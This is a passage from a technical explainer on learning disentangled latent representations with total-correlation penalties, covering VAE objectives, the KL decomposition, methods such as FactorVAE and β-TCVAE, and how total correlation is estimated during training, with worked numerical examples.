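# Disentangling latent representations with total-correlation penalties: method, evidence, and use for interpretability and controllable generation

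## What are independent latent factors, and what does total correlation measure?

Disentangled representation learning is a branch of machine learning that aims to describe data compactly, with each number standing for one property. The data are usually images. A photograph of a chair contains many pixel values, but a few properties, namely the chair's design, the camera angle and the light, account for most of the differences between such photographs. A factor of variation is a property that can change while the others stay fixed. A model assigns each input a set of numbers called its latent code, and each number is a latent dimension. "Latent" means that the model infers these numbers from the pixels and nobody measured them.

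Methods based on total correlation (TC) try to learn, without labels, a code that captures each real factor in its own dimension. If the factors vary independently, the dimensions of such a code will be independent too. The methods rest on the conjecture that training a code to have independent dimensions may therefore recover the factors. TC measures how far a set of variables is from being independent.

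### Two data sets with known factors

Checking whether a model has found the real factors requires knowing what they are. Nobody knows this for photographs, so researchers test on synthetic images. *dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) contains 737,280 noise-free black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels, each showing one flat white shape. The shape is a square, an ellipse or a heart, and it varies across 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, giving 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 images. The makers describe the set as a unit test and list colour as a sixth factor, though every shape is white. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) uses the same images under the name 2D Shapes and counts five factors.

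One of these images shows a heart at scale 0.8, slightly tilted, in the upper left of the frame. Five numbers determine all 4,096 pixels in the image.

*3D Shapes Dataset* (Burgess and Kim, 2018) is the harder companion set, with shadows and a background. It contains 480,000 rendered colour images of an object in a simple room, again one for each combination of six factors: floor hue, wall hue and object hue (10 values each), scale (8), shape (4) and orientation (15).

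Because each data set has no missing or repeated combinations of factor values, its factors are exactly independent. For example, knowing that the shape is a heart gives no information about its position. Few collections of real images have this property.

### The variational autoencoder

Most of the methods build on the variational autoencoder (VAE), introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013). A VAE joins two neural networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes an image, such as the heart, and returns a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent dimension $j$. Together these describe a Gaussian distribution over the codes that could have produced the image, called the posterior for that image. In the standard version, the posterior is diagonal, meaning that the latent dimensions have no covariance for a given image. The decoder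 takes one code sampled from the posterior and returns, for each of the 4,096 pixels, a probability that the pixel is white.

Sampling would normally block training, because one cannot differentiate through a random draw. Kingma and Welling write the sample as $z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$, with $\epsilon_j$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. All the randomness is then in $\epsilon_j$, which does not depend on the encoder, so gradients can pass through $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ to the encoder's weights.

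The model also needs a prior $p(z)$, a fixed distribution over codes, usually independent standard Gaussians. To generate a new image one samples a code from the prior and decodes it, which works only if the codes of real images lie roughly where the prior puts them. Training therefore maximises, on average over the data, an objective with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

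Here $q(z|x)$ is the posterior and $p(x|z)$ is the decoder. The first term is higher when reconstruction is more accurate. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. $\mathrm{KL}(a\,\|\,b)$ is the average of $\log(a/b)$ over samples from $a$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The whole expression is a lower bound on $\log p(x)$, the log-probability of the image under the model.

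With Gaussians the KL term has a closed form, and each dimension contributes $\tfrac12(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2)$. Suppose one dimension records the heart's horizontal position with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. It adds about 2.93 nats to the KL term (one nat is about 1.44 bits). A dimension with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds nothing and carries no information about the image, which is called posterior collapse. Training keeps a dimension in use only where the gain in reconstruction outweighs the KL penalty. This is convenient because spare dimensions go unused, but a real factor may also be dropped if encoding it improves reconstruction too little. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, gave all their models ten latent dimensions, a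 standard choice. Only five factors vary in dSprites, so a perfect solution would leave five dimensions unused.

So far everything concerns one image at a time. Independence between latent dimensions is a matter of the whole data set, and the relevant distribution is the aggregate posterior, the average of the posteriors over all $N$ images:

$$q(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} q(z|x^{(i)})$$

For dSprites this is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussian clouds. The dimensions are independent within each cloud by construction, but they may be dependent in the mixture. For example, a data set might have two images whose clouds are centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each dimension. In the mixture, a high first number nearly always goes with a high second one, and the correlation is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8.

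### From entropy to total correlation

The entropy $H(X)$ of a variable is the average of $-\log p(x)$: how uncertain one is about its value before seeing it. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the entropy of the other. Satosi Watanabe studied an extension to any number of variables in 1960 and called it total correlation. For a latent code with $d$ dimensions it is the KL divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals (the distributions of the single dimensions, each taken alone):

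$$\mathrm{TC}(z) = \mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_{j=1}^{d} q(z_j)\Big) = \sum_{j=1}^{d} H(z_j) - H(z)$$

The second form follows from the first by splitting the logarithm of the ratio, because the average of $\log q(z)$ is $-H(z)$ and the average of each $-\log q(z_j)$ is $H(z_j)$. The *Total Correlation* page in the documentation for dit, an information-theory software library, gives both forms and the two properties that make the quantity useful: it is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. With two variables, it reduces to mutual information, as Austin (2020) notes in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*.

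The entropy form can be applied directly to the dSprites factors. Each factor takes its values equally often, so the marginal entropies are ln 3, ln 6, ln 40, ln 32 and ln 32, which add up to 13.51 nats. The joint entropy is ln 737,280, also 13.51 nats, so the total correlation is zero, as it must be for a complete grid. If we keep only the images whose horizontal and vertical positions have the same index, all the shapes lie on one diagonal. Each position still takes 32 equally common values, so the marginal entropies do not change, but the joint entropy drops by ln 32. The total correlation is now 3.47 nats, the full entropy of one position, because either position determines the other.

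For continuous codes the standard example is a pair of Gaussians. Let two variables have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Each has entropy ½ ln(2πe), about 1.419 nats. Their joint entropy is ln(2πe) + ½ ln(1 − 0.64), about 2.327 nats. The difference is

$$\mathrm{TC} = -\tfrac12 \ln(1 - 0.8^2) = -\tfrac12 \ln 0.36 \approx 0.51 \text{ nats.}$$

The value is far from linear in the correlation. The same formula gives 0.05 nats at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.96 nats at 0.99, and the value grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

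Jointly Gaussian variables are dependent only through their correlations, but other variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent. For example, let $X$ be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let $Y = X^2$. The covariance is zero because the positive and negative cases cancel, yet $X$ determines $Y$ completely. Total correlation includes this dependence. $H(X)$ is 1.10 nats and $H(Y)$ is 0.64, while the joint entropy is 1.10 because $Y$ adds nothing once $X$ is known. TC is therefore 0.64 nats, more than for the two Gaussians with correlation 0.8.

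Checking the variables in pairs can also miss dependence. Suppose two fair coins are tossed and a third variable records whether they agree. Any two of the three variables are independent, so every pairwise mutual information is zero. But any two determine the third, and TC is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because TC is a single number, it doesn't show which variables depend on which.

These distinctions affect how to read published TC values. Locatello and colleagues computed TC for trained models by fitting a Gaussian to the codes, which detects only linear dependence and would have given zero for the $X^2$ example. They therefore described the sampled codes as uncorrelated rather than independent. They also distinguished the sampled code from the encoder's mean, which people usually take as the representation. In the two-image example above, the samples have a correlation of 0.8 and the means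 a correlation of 1. In nearly all the methods they compared, stronger regularisation lowered the TC of the samples, while the TC of the means generally rose.

### Independent, disentangled, nameable

Researchers sought codes with independent parts before the VAE existed. In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training an autoencoder with a penalty on how well one latent dimension can be predicted from the others, which Kim and Mnih list among the early works on unsupervised disentangling. Bengio, Courville and Vincent popularized the vocabulary of factors in their 2012 review, *Representation Learning*. They observed that the factors behind real data tend to change independently of one another, and they distinguished disentangling from the more familiar aim of invariance. An invariant feature discards whatever does not matter for the task. Since one rarely knows in advance what will matter,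 they preferred to separate as many factors and discard as little information as possible.

Kim and Mnih credit the same review with the working definition that most later papers use, in which a change in one latent dimension corresponds to a change in one factor, and the dimension is relatively unaffected by changes in other factors. Locatello and colleagues state the intuition in the opposite direction: a change in one factor should change one dimension. The two versions differ when a code is redundant. If two dimensions both track horizontal position, each still corresponds to a single factor, but moving the heart sideways changes both dimensions. A disentangled representation in the strict sense satisfies both versions, with each factor carried by its own latent dimension.

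*Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives a looser definition, which requires only that a simple transformation can recover each factor, ideally from a few elements of the code. Locatello and colleagues found no widely accepted formal definition. Kim and Mnih call their own "clearly a simplistic one" and consider it better suited to synthetic data than to most realistic datasets, because it doesn't allow correlated factors or hierarchies among them.

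Independence, disentanglement and meaning can occur separately, though much writing on the subject treats them as one property. In a representation that has all three, the dimensions are statistically independent of one another, each dimension matches one real factor, and a person can name each one. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, group these properties with causality when they describe the goal of unsupervised representation learning as a quest for "disentangled, semantically meaningful, statistically independent and causal factors of variation".

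dSprites is enough to pull them apart. Number the horizontal positions $x$ and the vertical positions $y$ from 0 to 31, and replace the pair $(x, y)$ with $(x, s)$, where $s$ is the remainder of $x + y$ after division by 32. Across the data set $x$ and $s$ are exactly independent, so the total correlation is still zero, and the new pair holds all the information in the old one. It is nevertheless not disentangled. Sliding the heart sideways changes both numbers, and raising $x$ while holding $s$ fixed moves the heart diagonally. A person could still name $s$ without trouble: it is the diagonal on which the shape lies, wrapping round at the edge of the frame. So independence is possible without a match to the factors, and so is a name.

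A factor can also be real without having a name. Kim and Mnih argue for learning without labels partly because human labelling may leave out factors that people find hard to identify.

Diagonals may describe position as well as rows and columns do, and nothing in the images rules that out. $x$ and $y$ are the true factors because the program that drew the shapes took them as its inputs. Bengio and colleagues had already suggested that some factors, such as an object's position in space, correspond to a group of numbers rather than a single one. On that view, the pair $(x, s)$ would be acceptable as long as position stayed separate from shape and size.

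A code can also have independent dimensions while holding no information. When every posterior equals the prior, the total correlation is zero and the code is empty. This is one of the cases behind Kim and Mnih's statement that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentangling. The claim that it is necessary depends on the assumption that the factors themselves are independent. Suppose we delete from dSprites every image in which a shape at one of the three largest scales is in the upper half of the frame. A code that lists the five true factors matches them as well as before, but its total correlation is now 0.17 nats because scale gives some information about vertical position.

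## How does a total-correlation penalty make latent dimensions independent?

An ordinary VAE already implicitly discourages dependence between its latent dimensions, because its KL term, averaged over the data set, is exactly the sum of three parts, one of which is total correlation (TC). Most of the methods below differ in how heavily they weight each part.

### Splitting the KL term

A KL divergence is an average log ratio. To average it over the data as well, pick an image at random, sample a code from its posterior, and write $\mathbb{E}$ for the average over both steps:

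$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x^{(i)})\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

Multiplying and dividing the ratio by the aggregate posterior $q(z)$ changes nothing, but it lets the logarithm split in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z|x)}{q(z)}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right] = I(x;z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

$I(x;z)$ is the mutual information between image and code, or how much a code reveals about which image it came from. It cannot exceed $\ln N$, which is 13.51 nats for dSprites. Kim and Mnih work with the split in this form. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, took it one step further by multiplying and dividing again, this time by the product of the marginals $\prod_j q(z_j)$. Because the prior is also a product over dimensions, what remains after TC separates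 into one term per dimension:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x^{(i)})\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \underbrace{I(x;z)}_{\text{information}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{TC}(z)}_{\text{dependence}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j}\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)}_{\text{mismatch}}$$

The mismatch measures how far each dimension's own distribution over the whole data set departs from its standard Gaussian prior. A dimension whose distribution has two separate peaks has a mismatch even if it is independent of all the others.

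In the two-image example from the previous section, the clouds are centered at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a standard deviation of 0.5. Their average KL term is 1.64 nats, of which 0.69 is information, 0.58 is TC and 0.37 is mismatch.

An encoder can lower the TC of this code by rearranging the codes or by adding noise. If it moves the clouds to (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and lets the second dimension follow the prior, TC falls to zero while the information drops only to 0.63 nats. If it instead leaves the centres alone and adds noise until the standard deviation is 1 in both dimensions, TC falls to 0.17 nats, but the clouds overlap and the information falls to 0.50 nats. Both changes reduce the TC penalty. Only the reconstruction term, which gets worse as information is lost, favours rearranging the codes over adding noise.

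### Where each method puts the weight

Irina Higgins and colleagues introduced β-VAE in 2017. It multiplies the whole KL term by a constant β, usually above 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \beta\,\big(\text{information} + \mathrm{TC} + \text{mismatch}\big)$$

FactorVAE, which Kim and Mnih proposed, keeps the ordinary VAE objective and subtracts an extra γ times TC:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Factor}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \big(\text{information} + \mathrm{TC} + \text{mismatch}\big) - \gamma\,\mathrm{TC}$$

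Chen and colleagues gave each part its own weight and tried several settings. Their final method, β-TCVAE, leaves information and mismatch at weight 1 and changes only the weight on TC:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta\text{-TC}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \text{information} - \beta\,\mathrm{TC} - \text{mismatch}$$

The FactorVAE objective includes TC with weight 1 inside the KL term and weight γ in a separate term, so its total weight is $1 + \gamma$. FactorVAE with a given γ therefore has the same objective as β-TCVAE with $\beta = \gamma + 1$. The two groups arrived at this objective independently and estimate TC differently, so models trained with the two methods can still differ.

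Suppose a trained encoder has 12 nats of information, 2 nats of TC and 1 nat of mismatch. These numbers are invented, but 12 nats would be nearly enough to tell every dSprites image from every other. The penalties on this encoder would be:

| Method | Information | TC | Mismatch | Total penalty (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 |
| β-VAE, β = 4 | 48 | 8 | 4 | 60 |
| FactorVAE, γ = 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 21 |
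| β-TCVAE, β = 4 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 21 |

All the methods except the plain VAE penalize TC equally. β-VAE also adds a 36-nat penalty on information, which is why its reconstructions blur. Suppose recording the exact tilt of a heart takes 1 nat of information, adds no TC or mismatch, and raises the log-probability of the image by 2.5 nats. A VAE or FactorVAE gains 1.5 nats by keeping the tilt in the code. A β-VAE at β = 4 would lose 1.5 nats, so training removes the tilt from the code. The same code then represents hearts at many tilts, and the decoder does best by giving each pixel its average value over them. The middle of the heart stays white and its edges turn grey. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, a 2018 analysis, likewise attributes the poorer reconstructions to information lost in the limited-capacity code.

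Severe information loss also harms disentangling, because a factor missing from the code cannot have its own dimension. Kim and Mnih conclude that disentangling should be best at some β above 1 and decline at higher values. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that β-TCVAE gave a better trade-off between modelling the data and disentangling than β-VAE, whose penalty on information was too strong at high β.

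It is less clear whether information needs a penalty. When Chen and colleagues set the information term's weight to zero, performance did not change significantly. An earlier model, the adversarial autoencoder, has no information term and penalises only the divergence between the aggregate posterior and the prior, which is TC plus mismatch. Kim and Mnih prefer to keep the information term at its ordinary weight because without it the objective is no longer a lower bound on the log-probability of the data. Their other reason is that a related model, the PixelGAN autoencoder, needed noise added to its encoder's input, which suggests that some limit on information is essential.

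Chen and colleagues also claim that the TC part is the reason β-VAE disentangles. The decomposition does not establish this, because it shows only that β-VAE penalises TC along with the other two parts. Later work proposed a different cause in the encoder's design.

### Why reconstruction has to hold the code in place

In the empty code from the previous section, every posterior equals the prior, so information, TC and mismatch are all zero. This code therefore minimises the penalty of every method in the table, for any values of β and γ.

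Only the reconstruction term penalizes this solution. For the invented encoder, emptying the code would reduce the rest of the loss by 15 nats under the plain VAE, 21 under FactorVAE and 60 under β-VAE. The full code gives a lower loss than an empty one only if it improves reconstruction by more than that amount. FactorVAE raises the plain VAE's threshold by 6 nats, but an encoder can avoid this increase by rearranging its codes to remove the dependence between dimensions. Under β-VAE, a code with perfectly independent dimensions would still incur the 48-nat penalty for information.

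Partial collapse also gives zero TC. If one dimension carries information and all the others follow the prior, the dimensions are independent, but the active one may still mix position, size and shape. A low TC value therefore means little without the reconstruction error, so Kim and Mnih compared methods at the same reconstruction quality. They reported higher disentanglement scores for FactorVAE than for β-VAE.

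### Related objectives

InfoGAN rewards information where a VAE penalises it. It builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator turns random numbers into images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, split the generator's input into noise $z$ and a small code $c$, and trained the generator to keep the mutual information between $c$ and the finished image high. The appendix to *Where and What?* (2021) states the objective as

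$$\min_{G,Q}\max_{D}\; V(G,D) - \beta\, I\big(c;G(c,z)\big)$$

where $V(G,D)$ is the ordinary GAN loss. $Q$ is an extra network that predicts $c$ from the image, which makes it possible to optimise a lower bound on the information. InfoGAN needs no TC penalty because the entries of $c$ are independent random draws from the start. The opposite sign on information is less of a contradiction than it seems. As Kim and Mnih point out, InfoGAN's information links random codes to generated images, whereas a VAE's links real images to their encodings.

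DIP-VAE replaces TC with a covariance penalty. Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan (2017), in *Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations*, wanted the aggregate posterior to match the prior. An exact penalty on $\mathrm{KL}(q(z)\,\|\,p(z))$ would add weight to TC and mismatch and leave information alone. This divergence has no closed form, and estimating it would have required training another network in competition with the VAE. They therefore matched only the covariances:

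$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DIP}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{VAE}} - \lambda_{od}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 - \lambda_{d}\sum_i (C_{ii}-1)^2$$

DIP-VAE-I uses the covariance matrix of the encoder's means as $C$, and DIP-VAE-II uses the covariance matrix of the sampled codes. Both are easy to compute from a batch of images, but neither detects dependence between uncorrelated variables, as in the $X^2$ example in the previous section.

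The choice of $C$ also determines whether an empty code is penalised. The means of an empty code never vary, so DIP-VAE-I adds a penalty of $\lambda_d$ for every dimension. DIP-VAE-II adds no penalty, because the samples already have the target covariance. DIP-VAE-I's resistance to collapse becomes a drawback when the code has more dimensions than the data have factors, because pushing every dimension to stay active may split one factor across several. Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-II for that case.

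The two λ weights need tuning for each data set. *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation* (2026) used DIP-VAE-II as a benchmark, with $\lambda_{od}$ ranging from 0.01 for football statistics to 5 for gene-expression data.

*Information Dropout* (Achille and Soatto, 2016), which preceded FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, trains networks to predict a target, such as the class of an image, from a noisy internal code. Its loss is the prediction error plus β times the code's information and γ times its TC. Achille and Soatto proved that if γ equals β, a single KL divergence between the posterior and a learned prior with independent dimensions can replace the information and TC terms. This follows from the three-part split of the KL divergence, because a learned prior can match every marginal, which removes the mismatch term and leaves information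 and TC, both with weight β.

When the target is the input itself and β = 1, the method becomes a VAE. Achille and Soatto also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, at several values of β. As β rose, TC fell. The test error also fell at first, but it rose sharply at the highest values of β because too little information passed through.

### α-TCVAE

FactorVAE and β-TCVAE avoid an extra penalty on information but do nothing to encourage it. Meo, Mahon and colleagues (2024), in *α-TCVAE*, set out to make each dimension informative as well. For a code with $d$ dimensions they maximise

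$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] - \frac{d\alpha}{d-\alpha}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,r(z|x)\big) - \frac{1-\alpha}{1-\alpha/d}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The new distribution, $r(z|x)$, is a Gaussian with the same mean and spread in every dimension for a given image. Its mean is an average of the means $\mu_j$ that gives the most weight to the most precise dimensions, and its spread is small if any dimension is precise. An unused dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is far from such a narrow Gaussian, so the new term pushes unused dimensions to carry information. In the main experiments, $d$ was usually 10 and α was 0.25, which gives weights of about 0.26 on the new term and 0.77 on the ordinary one.

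Despite its name, the objective has no explicit TC penalty, and its derivation does not explain why the dimensions should become independent. Meo and colleagues derive it as a lower bound on $\mathrm{TC}(z) - \mathrm{TC}(z|x)$, which they aim to raise. With a diagonal posterior, $\mathrm{TC}(z|x)$ is zero, so they are aiming to raise $\mathrm{TC}(z)$, which FactorVAE lowers. The only pressure towards independence comes from the ordinary KL term, which has a lower weight than in a plain VAE. They also describe α = 0 as the β-VAE case, but the printed formula then gives the KL term a weight of 1, which makes it a plain VAE.

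The method may still work for other reasons. Meo and colleagues compared it with a plain VAE, β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE and one further variant, using five random seeds. Its disentanglement scores were slightly better on 3D Shapes and rendered teapots, and clearly better on Cars3D (rendered cars) and MPI3D-Real (photographs of objects on a robot arm). No model learned a disentangled code on CelebA (celebrity portraits).

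The scores were best for α between 0.25 and 0.5 and declined as α approached 1. The decline would be expected if the shared target in $r(z|x)$ also pulls the dimensions towards one another, though Meo and colleagues attribute it to the shrinking weight of the ordinary KL term.

### λβ-VAE

Vu, Wan and Wei (2026), in *Mutual Information Collapse Explains Disentanglement Failure in β-VAEs*, ask why β-VAE's disentanglement scores peak at a moderate β and then decline. They first study a case simple enough for proof, with Gaussian data and a linear encoder and decoder. For any β above 1, each application of the conditions for an optimum shrinks the encoder's response to its input by about a factor of β, so ten applications at β = 2 shrink it roughly a thousandfold. In the limit, the code contains no information about the true factors, and scores that depend on that information fall to zero.

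The theorem is limited because it assumes a decoder that can learn any pattern of correlated noise. Such a decoder can reproduce the distribution of Gaussian data without a code, so using a code doesn't improve the training objective at β = 1 and makes it worse at any higher value. Image decoders usually treat pixels as independent given the code, so they need the code to get the shapes right. Higgins and colleagues used β between 4 and 250, depending on the data set, and their codes did not all collapse. In their own experiments with deep networks, Vu and colleagues found that the decline was gradual.

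Their remedy adds a squared reconstruction error to the β-VAE loss. With $\hat{x}$ for the reconstructed image, training minimises

$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$$

The experiments used dSprites, 3D Shapes and MPI3D-Real, with 15 latent dimensions and ten seeds. Each model trained for 150,000 steps as a β-VAE, with β between 1 and 256, and then for another 50,000 steps with an added term whose weight, λ, was between 0 and 32. Without this term, disentanglement scores fell at large β on all three data sets, most of all on MPI3D-Real. With a positive λ, reconstructions improved and the scores stayed high over a wider range of β.

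With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance $s^2$, a common choice, λ and β are not separate controls, although Vu and colleagues present λ as protecting information while β enforces independence. The decoder's log-probability is already a squared error, so adding λ has the same effect as replacing β with $\beta/(1 + 2\lambda s^2)$. The decoders in the image experiments were not Gaussian, so the equivalence there is only approximate, but part of the recovery may come from weaker regularisation. Lowering β for the last 50,000 steps would have tested this, but the paper describes no such run. It also does not compare the method with FactorVAE or β-TCVAE, which avoid the extra penalty on information. Vu and colleagues acknowledge that an informative code may still not align with the true factors.

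## How is total correlation estimated during training?

Computing total correlation (TC) exactly would require a pass through the whole data set at every training step. TC is the average of $\log q(z) - \sum_j \log q(z_j)$ over codes sampled from the aggregate posterior $q(z)$, which for dSprites is a mixture of 737,280 Gaussians, one per image. Each update to the encoder changes all of these Gaussians. With batches of 64, an exact calculation would encode 11,520 times as many images at each step as the batch contains, and Kim and Mnih trained for 300,000 steps. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE instead approximate TC from one or two batches.

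### FactorVAE's classifier

Although $q(z)$ is expensive to evaluate, sampling from it is cheap: pick an image at random, encode it and draw a code from its posterior. FactorVAE needs only samples. Each training step works as follows:

1. Encode a batch of images and sample one code for each. These codes come from $q(z)$.
2. Encode another batch and shuffle its codes separately in each dimension, so that a shuffled code may take its first number from one image and its second from another. Shuffling preserves the distribution of each dimension and breaks the links between them, so the shuffled codes imitate samples from $\prod_j q(z_j)$.
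3. Train a classifier to output the probability $D(z)$ that a code is an unshuffled one.
4. Average $\log \frac{D(z)}{1-D(z)}$ over the unshuffled codes and use the result as the TC term in the VAE's loss.

The classifier's log odds can be used to estimate TC because the best possible classifier outputs $D = q/(q+\bar q)$, where $\bar q$ is the product of the marginals. Its odds are then $q/\bar q$, the ratio in the definition of TC. In the two-image example, the clouds are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). After shuffling, about half the codes lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1), where real codes almost never fall. At (1, 1), real codes are therefore twice as dense as shuffled ones, so the best classifier outputs 2/3 and the log odds are ln 2, or 0.69. Codes between the clouds have lower log odds, and the average over real codes is 0.58 nats, the true TC.

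The VAE's update treats the classifier as fixed, even though changing the encoder also changes $q$ and $\bar q$. If the classifier is ideal, the resulting gradient is still exactly that of TC, because the neglected terms are averages of $\nabla \log q(z)$ and $\nabla \log q(z_j)$ over $q(z)$ and $q(z_j)$ respectively, which are always zero.

Kim and Mnih found training stable with a batch of 64 for ten latent dimensions. Their classifier had six hidden layers of 1,000 units, or about five million weights, roughly ten times as many as the dSprites encoder and decoder combined. Smaller classifiers also worked, though results improved slightly as classifiers grew to that size. GANs often become unstable when a strong discriminator compares image distributions that do not overlap. Kim and Mnih could use a strong classifier because it compared overlapping distributions of ten-number codes.

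On dSprites, the classifier consistently underestimated TC. The true TC still fell during training and was lower with a higher γ, so the gradients were good enough to reduce dependence. A classifier that lags behind the encoder would produce this error. In the extreme case, it outputs 1/2 for every code, and the estimate is zero however dependent the dimensions are. The encoder also receives no pressure to remove dependence the classifier has not detected.

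Other groups had more mixed results. Locatello and colleagues found low TC in FactorVAE's sampled codes on six of their seven data sets, but TC did not seem to fall further as γ rose from 10 to 100. Chen and colleagues found that FactorVAE did worse than β-VAE on dSprites when the networks were fully connected, even though they tuned FactorVAE's penalty weight and trained it for twice as many iterations. *Independence Constrained Disentangled Representation Learning from Epistemological Perspective* (2024) applies the same classifier and shuffling to a GAN instead of a VAE, using an extra network to infer codes from the generated images.

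### β-TCVAE's minibatch estimator

TC can also be estimated without a classifier, by replacing the average over all $N$ posteriors with an average over a batch. Kim and Mnih tried this and got negative values even with a batch of 10,000, although the true TC is never negative. The posteriors become narrow as training proceeds, so a code from an image outside the batch usually lies far from every posterior in the batch, and its estimated joint density is almost zero. The estimated marginal densities do not have this problem, because in any single dimension some posterior in the batch is likely to be close.

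β-TCVAE keeps the code's own image in the batch. For a batch of $M$ images, Chen and colleagues estimate

$$\log q(z_i) \approx \log \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{j=1}^{M} q(z_i|x_j)$$

and treat each marginal in the same way. The method needs no extra network, and the batch has already supplied all the posteriors. Its disadvantage is a bias that depends on how much the posteriors overlap.

Suppose the dataset has 1,000 images and the batch has 10, and let $g$ be the density of a code under its own posterior. If no posteriors overlap, the true density is $g/1000$, because only the code's own posterior contributes to the mixture. The batch sum is also $g$, but the estimator divides it by 10,000, so the estimated log density is too low by ln 10, about 2.3 nats. If all the posteriors coincide, the true density is $g$. The batch sum is then $10g$ and the estimate is $g/1000$, so the estimated log density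 is too low by ln 1,000, about 6.9 nats.

In TC, the marginals enter with the opposite sign, and there are more of them. Ten dimensions contribute ten errors that raise the estimate, against one from the joint density that lowers it. When the posteriors are separate in every dimension or coincide in every dimension, the net error is nine times the error in a single log density:

| Posteriors | True TC (nats) | Estimated TC (nats) | Error (nats) |
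|---|---|---|---|
| Separate in every dimension | 62.2 | 82.9 | 20.7 |
| All coincide | 0 | 62.2 | 62.2 |

The estimate for an empty code with independent dimensions is thus 62 nats. A TC value from this estimator therefore means little on its own. Chen and colleagues' statement that the estimator is a lower bound applies to the log density, not to TC.

The error in the estimate affects training because it is not constant, so it changes the gradient. Between the two rows of the table, the true TC falls by 62.2 nats but the estimate falls by only 20.7, so along any path from one to the other the gradient is on average a third of what it should be. The estimator gives too much weight to a code's own posterior. Suppose that posterior has density $g$ at the code and each of the other 999 has density $0.01g$. Together, the other 999 account for 91% of the true mixture density there, and should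 have that much influence on the gradient of $\log q(z)$. In a batch of ten, the nine others account for only 8% of the estimated density.

Chen and colleagues also derived a stratified version that corrects the weights. The code's own posterior gets a weight of $1/N$, and the others in the batch share the rest. These weights are correct at both extremes in the table and give an unbiased estimate of $q(z)$, but not of its logarithm. Suppose five of the other 999 posteriors coincide with the code's own. A sample of ten others includes none of the five about 95% of the time, and the estimated log density is then too low by ln 6, or 1.8 nats. When the sample includes one of them, the estimate is 2.8 nats too high. On average, the estimated log density is about 1.6 nats too low.

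The two versions performed similarly in preliminary experiments, so Chen and colleagues kept the simpler one. They used large batches to limit the bias (2,048 images, according to Locatello and colleagues), but found that smaller batches were still effective in a test on synthetic faces at β = 6. Locatello and colleagues relied on that test when they ran β-TCVAE with a batch size of 64. The test covers only one data set and one penalty weight, so it is weak evidence that batch size never matters.

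### Sampled codes and mean codes

Both estimators measure dependence in sampled codes, but people usually use the encoder's means instead. Locatello and colleagues compared total correlation in the codes and the means by encoding 10,000 images with each model and fitting Gaussians to the results. They could not use the minibatch estimator for the means because a mean is a single point with no posterior density.

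As the penalty grew stronger, the samples' TC fell and the means' TC rose, most clearly in β-VAE and β-TCVAE. The means' TC rose less in FactorVAE and was consistently low in DIP-VAE-I. Results were mixed for DIP-VAE-II, which penalises the covariance of the samples. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that this method produced nearly uncorrelated means on 3D Shapes but not on dSprites or MPI3D.

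Both trends can occur together because of the noise that the encoder adds. With a diagonal posterior,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(z) = \mathrm{Cov}(\mu) + \text{a diagonal matrix of average noise variances.}$$

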